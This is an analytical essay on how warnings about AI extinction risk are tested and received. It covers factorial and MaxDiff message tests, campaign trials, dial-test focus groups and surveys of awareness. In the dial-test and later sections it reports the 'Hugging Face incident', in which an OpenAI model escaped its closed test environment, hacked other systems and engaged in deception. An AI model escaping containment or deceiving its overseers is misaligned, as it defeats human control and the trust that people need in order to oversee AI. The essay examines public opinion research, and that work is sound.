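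Press warnings nearly always combine several kinds of argument, as Hou and colleagues' packet of frightening articles did. These studies therefore cannot show whether an expert, an analogy or a scenario raised perceived risk, or whether one of them weakened the effect of the others.

Researchers can separate the effects of an article's parts with a factorial experiment, in which they include or omit each part at random. If the parts are an expert quotation, an analogy and a scenario, the article has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. If 1,200 people each read one version, about 600 see the expert quotation and 600 don't, and the other two parts are equally common in both groups. Researchers can compare the same 1,200 people in the same way to test the analogy and the scenario. The experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.16 standard deviations for each part. Finding out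 whether the parts strengthen or weaken each other's effects would take many more people.

### After the survey ends

None of these studies reports any measurement taken after the session in which people saw the warning. Johanna asked whether participants intended to read more in the next six months but didn't check six months later whether they had. Otto says that the Observatory didn't investigate how long its effects lasted, and cites earlier research in which about half of an effect tended to persist. If that holds here, the Observatory's rise of 6.8 points would shrink to about 3.4.

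Smaller effects are also harder to detect. An experiment needs about 400 people per group for an 80% chance of finding an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. If half of the effect has faded by the time researchers ask again, they need about 1,600 people per group to answer the second survey, and they have to recruit more than that at the start because some won't come back.

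## Extinction against jobs and children: campaign message tests

Press experiments measure what readers believe. Campaigners also want people to sign petitions and write to politicians, and they don't have to talk about extinction. In October 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which works on public awareness of AI, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction did worst. *From catastrophic to concrete*, the report on the test, concludes that existential risk isn't an effective theme for engaging the public.

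### Picking the best and worst of four

The team wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), forces people to choose between messages, whereas people who rate messages one at a time often give them all high marks.

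The simplest MaxDiff score subtracts the "least compelling" picks from the "most compelling" picks and divides by the number of times the message appeared. Suppose a jobs message appears 1,000 times, and people pick it as the most compelling 400 times and the least compelling 150 times:

score = (400 − 150) / 1,000 = +0.25

An extinction message with the opposite record would score −0.25. A message scores zero if it gets the same number of each kind of pick, or no picks at all.

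Every question produces one pick of each kind, so the scores of all 18 messages average about zero, and some have to be negative even if every message would get people to act. It is also hard to tell from the scores how large the differences are. An extinction message would score −1, the lowest possible score, whether every respondent found it ridiculous or only slightly less compelling than the messages shown beside it.

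Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the margin of error on its score is only about ±0.02. The wording of the messages is a much larger source of uncertainty. The mental health message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" scored so badly that it lowered the average for the whole theme, while the other two messages averaged zero. With only three messages per theme, a couple that happened to be poorly worded could have lowered the extinction theme's score in the same way.

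Chance alone probably doesn't explain the ranking, though. If themes made no difference, jobs and children would take the top two places and extinction the last in only 1 of 60 random orders. But the team had concluded from earlier polling that jobs and children were promising themes and extinction was not. People who expect a theme to fail may write weaker messages about it without meaning to.

Extinction ranked last or second to last among the themes in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality, and messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

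### Do people avoid reminders of death?

*From catastrophic to concrete* attributes the failure of extinction messages partly to people's poor grasp of exponential growth, and also to two other psychological causes. The first comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious and defensive, so they cling to their existing beliefs and minimise or avoid the reminder. A slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" might therefore get attention at first and then be dismissed. The second is the self-reference effect, people's tendency to remember information better when they can relate it to their own lives. People can relate more easily to a warning about jobs, which most have worried about, than to one about an AI takeover, which nobody has experienced.

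The test didn't measure either cause. Respondents weren't asked whether a message made them think of death or how personal it felt. The paper acknowledges that these explanations are only inferred from research on other subjects.

Its own results also fit them poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about inequality, which needn't involve death. Many people also associated the children's theme with death. In focus groups, participants repeatedly mentioned Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after becoming absorbed in conversations with chatbots. Even if people avoid only thoughts of their own death, messages about weapons of mass destruction should put them off, because such weapons could kill them too.

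The paper raises a similar difficulty with *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion although it showed death on an enormous scale. The paper's answer is that viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War, which would explain why the film felt real to them. But this also implies that people can engage with a reminder of death if the danger feels real, which weakens the avoidance of death as an explanation.

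Self-reference, or a message's link to one's own life, explains more of the results, but not all of them. People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children, although most people of that age have retired. They may have been thinking of their children's jobs. People without children ranked the children's theme second. Concern for others would explain both results at least as well as self-reference.

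A simpler explanation is that respondents may not have believed AI could cause extinction, or may have believed it but doubted that a petition would help. Someone with that doubt could take extinction more seriously than unemployment and still pick the jobs message as more likely to make them act.

An experiment could test the two proposed causes by varying them separately. One group would read that AI could kill everyone, and another that it could permanently take control away from humanity. Half of each group would also read a line about what this would mean for their own family. If reminders of death cause dismissal, the text about killing should raise perceived risk less than the text about losing control, with or without the family line. A strong form of this theory already looks doubtful, since Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines made readers more likely to say that AI could cause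 a catastrophe.

### Saying what would motivate you

MaxDiff ranks messages by what people say would move them, not by whether the messages change their beliefs, and people may misjudge what would make them act. A field experiment avoids that misjudgment by measuring how people respond to real messages. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes an experiment with Extinction Rebellion UK that reached more than 350,000 Facebook users with advertisements for local climate events and compared urgent appeals with polite requests.

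A message can change attitudes without changing behaviour. *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest* (Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) compared five messages defending that right with an unrelated text, in a trial with about 3,500 British adults. All five made attitudes more positive, and three made people more willing to act. Only the message showing that protest works changed what people did. It raised the share who clicked through to a petition or a tool for contacting their MP by two percentage points.

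The same organisation, Social Change Lab, ran a randomised trial of 11 arguments about AI's harms, measuring willingness to act among 3,467 people. It reports in Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally* that environmental harm ranked first, job losses much lower and extinction last. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an EA Forum post by a technology founder, gives some of the scores: 100 for environmental harm, 58 for jobs, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction.

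Extinction therefore came last in two countries and by two methods, which is better evidence than either result alone. The rest of the ranking was less consistent. Jobs came first in the American test but scored in the middle in the British one, which also included environmental harm. The scores also don't show how much the extinction argument moved people. A score of 14 on an index where the top argument gets 100 could mean a small increase in willingness to act, or none.

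More than a quarter of participants in the British trial signed a real petition for AI regulation, so their interest went beyond answering questions. If each participant read one argument, about 300 people read each one. With groups that size, a difference in signing rates of less than about seven percentage points between two arguments could plausibly be due to chance.

### The case for naming extinction

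Some campaigners prefer to state the extinction risk directly, partly because people who join a campaign about jobs may ask for policies about jobs. Retraining grants for people who lose work to AI, for example, would not stop an AI from escaping human control.

*From catastrophic to concrete* argues that anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to mandatory safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help against catastrophic risks. But the paper concedes that a campaign could end with something like parental controls, which might satisfy the public without making a catastrophe less likely. The outcome would depend on whether campaigners deliberately connected the smaller harm to broader rules.

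80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* gives a different reason for candour. It argues that people judge which views are reasonable by listening to those they trust, so anyone worried about an AI catastrophe should tell friends and colleagues openly. If everyone who fears extinction talks about electricity bills instead, their friends won't learn that sensible people fear extinction. The article doesn't test this advice, and a warning from a friend may affect people differently from an anonymous message in a survey.

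The campaign group ControlAI opens its *Sign our open statement* with warnings from Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads that AI threatens human extinction. It asks governments for binding rules against dangerous models. More than 200,000 people have signed, and over 100 British lawmakers have supported ControlAI's statement about AI risk. This shows that a message about extinction can get people to act, but not whether a message about jobs would have attracted more or fewer signatures, because nobody sent one to a comparable group. Lawmakers are also an unusual audience, since campaigners can meet them in person and answer their objections.

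Critics of the direct approach make equally loose comparisons. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts a PauseAI protest in London in February 2026, which drew about 300 people, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected over 1,800 signatures. But signing a petition takes far less effort than marching, and ControlAI's petition has over a hundred times as many signatures as the one in Pennsylvania. The march was also about much more than extinction. PauseAI organised it with a new group called Pull the Plug, and marchers were also concerned about art, democracy and work, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. PauseAI's protest the previous summer had attracted only a few dozen people.

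The EA Forum post also cites a Seismic Foundation survey as evidence that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, even though talk of extinction increased. But *From catastrophic to concrete*, whose lead author works for Seismic, cites the same survey, among others, as evidence that such concern has held steady at around 60%. Because these accounts conflict, the survey can't support a claim that warnings about extinction backfired by reducing concern.

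One commenter on the post worries about AI's present harms, thinks the arguments that AI could cause extinction are wrong, and would refuse to join a movement devoted solely to preventing extinction. Leading with extinction could lose people like this whom another message would have gained, and no ranking of messages would reveal that loss. Others may join only because they fear extinction. The relative size of these two groups matters more to a campaign than which message the average respondent prefers, because a movement needs committed people and can succeed with a small minority of the public.

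### What a dial test adds

Campaigners could combine themes by starting with present harms and working up to extinction. The research firm Engagious recommends this approach after testing it in focus groups. Rich Thau, who runs the firm, is known for focus groups with American swing voters, as in WBUR's *Some North Carolina swing voters think Trump is out of touch* (2026).

In a dial test, people listen to a script and continuously turn a dial or move an on-screen slider to show how favourably they are reacting. Software averages their responses into a line that tracks the script, so researchers can see which sentences raised or lowered approval. A moderator then asks the group why. Unlike a MaxDiff question, where people judge each sentence on its own, a dial test can show how they react to a sentence after hearing everything before it.

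Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in late July and mid-August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It recommends telling the story in this order:

1. Present problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
2. Recent misbehaviour by AI: an OpenAI model that escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception, an episode known as the Hugging Face incident.
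3. Future catastrophe: people using AI to cause mass harm or gain control over others, and AI threatening humanity by itself.
4. Remedies: government tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reports, a "kill switch", tighter controls on chip exports, freedom for states to pass safety laws, and more local say over data centres.

Participants didn't accept the message that AI was making people dumber, because those who used AI didn't feel dumber, though they did worry about children. The message "AI is dehumanizing" did much better in the second round. Warnings from company leaders convinced many liberals but not conservatives.

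Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that regulators would do their job. Engagious also tested an optimistic script from the other side. Participants didn't believe many of its promises about health, food and the economy, and they weren't impressed by the idea of AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children.

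After hearing about the incident, participants mentioned *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and other science fiction. The second script had acknowledged that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and Engagious thinks this gave people a familiar reference point. These associations evidently didn't stop the account of the incident from working in these groups, perhaps because fiction can seem more plausible once something similar has happened.

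These focus groups can't establish that raising present problems before catastrophe works. Engagious expected to favor that order before it did the research, and its summary reports no group that heard about catastrophe first. Participants may also have influenced one another in discussion. The summary doesn't name a client or say how many people took part, and the same firm tested both the safety script and the optimistic one, so readers can't tell whether the optimistic script was as good as its supporters could have made it. A proper test would randomly assign several hundred people to hear the same material in one order or the other.

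In the first round, participants supported the six remedies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe, which may matter more for policy than the order does. If that holds for the wider public, a campaign for those remedies may not need to convince people that AI could cause extinction. A campaign to halt AI development might still need to, because a halt would require people to give up far more.

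### When a warning comes true

A real incident can give people evidence, whereas a hypothetical story mainly gives them something to imagine. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI companies can't reliably contain their systems. She also thinks an escape like the Hugging Face incident is four times as likely if they can't as if they can:

prior odds 1 : 9, multiplied by 4 = 4 : 9, or about 31%

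An invented story about the same escape shouldn't change her estimate in this way, because someone could have written it whether or not the companies had their systems under control.

The 31% is her estimate of the chance that companies can't contain their systems, which is much less severe than extinction. She might find the incident partly reassuring, since humanity survived it.

Search data suggest that real events get more attention than warnings. *From catastrophic to concrete* reports that few people searched Google for "AI extinction" even after the 2023 statement, and that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when Adam Raine's suicide made the news. It also notes that search data are a limited guide to public priorities. People may look up a tragic story without changing their minds about AI.

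### From 7% to 34%

The Existential Risk Observatory has tracked how many people name AI as an extinction risk without being prompted. It asks Americans on Prolific to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. Anyone who mentions AI, robots or computers counts as aware, but "technology" is too vague to count. Each survey had about 300 respondents, according to its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*.

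| Survey | Named AI | Change since the previous survey | Average change per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | +5 points | 1.25 |
| April 2024 | 15% | +3 points | 0.25 |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 points | 0.45 |
| August 2026 | 34% | +10 points | 1.25 |

The latest rise in awareness is probably real, at least among people who use Prolific. If awareness hadn't changed since December, a gap of ten points or more would occur less than 1% of the time. But the true rise could be anywhere from about 3 to 17 points. There is weaker evidence that awareness is rising faster than before, because a change of pace this large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The Observatory calls the acceleration speculative and says the 34% figure isn't very meaningful by itself.

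People can also name AI without thinking extinction is likely. Someone who lists nuclear war first, a pandemic second and AI third counts as aware, even if they think the chance of AI causing extinction is one in a million. When Otto reported the 24% figure in December, he thought majority support for regulation aimed specifically at extinction was still unlikely.

The Observatory's latest update suggests that faster progress in AI and a heavily covered "rogue AI summer" caused the rise. The Hugging Face incident was that summer's best-known episode. This explanation is plausible, but the surveys can't confirm it. The last two surveys were eight months apart, and awareness may have risen before the summer began. New AI models, arguments over data centres and warnings from AI companies also reached the public in those months. There was no control group, because everyone in the country lived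 through the same events. Prolific's users may also have become more aware than other Americans because researchers keep asking them about AI.

The Hugging Face incident could have caused the ten-point rise even though most of Engagious's participants hadn't heard of it, because a rise of that size requires only one person in ten to change their answer. Researchers could have tested the incident's effect on people who hadn't heard of it by telling a random half of them about it and then asking all of them the Observatory's question. To study the effect on the whole country, they could run the survey every week, which would at least show whether awareness jumped after an incident or had been climbing for months.

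A poll taken once during a news story is even harder to interpret. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico on 13–15 September, just after current and former Anthropic employees had warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Without results for the same question from a few weeks earlier, we can't tell how much the warnings contributed.

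Longer trends suggest that events don't affect everyone equally. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. If alarming incidents had been the main cause, conservatives should have become more worried too, unless they heard less about the incidents or trusted the reports less. Engagious found that conservatives did respond once someone explained the Hugging Face incident to them, so many may not have known about it.
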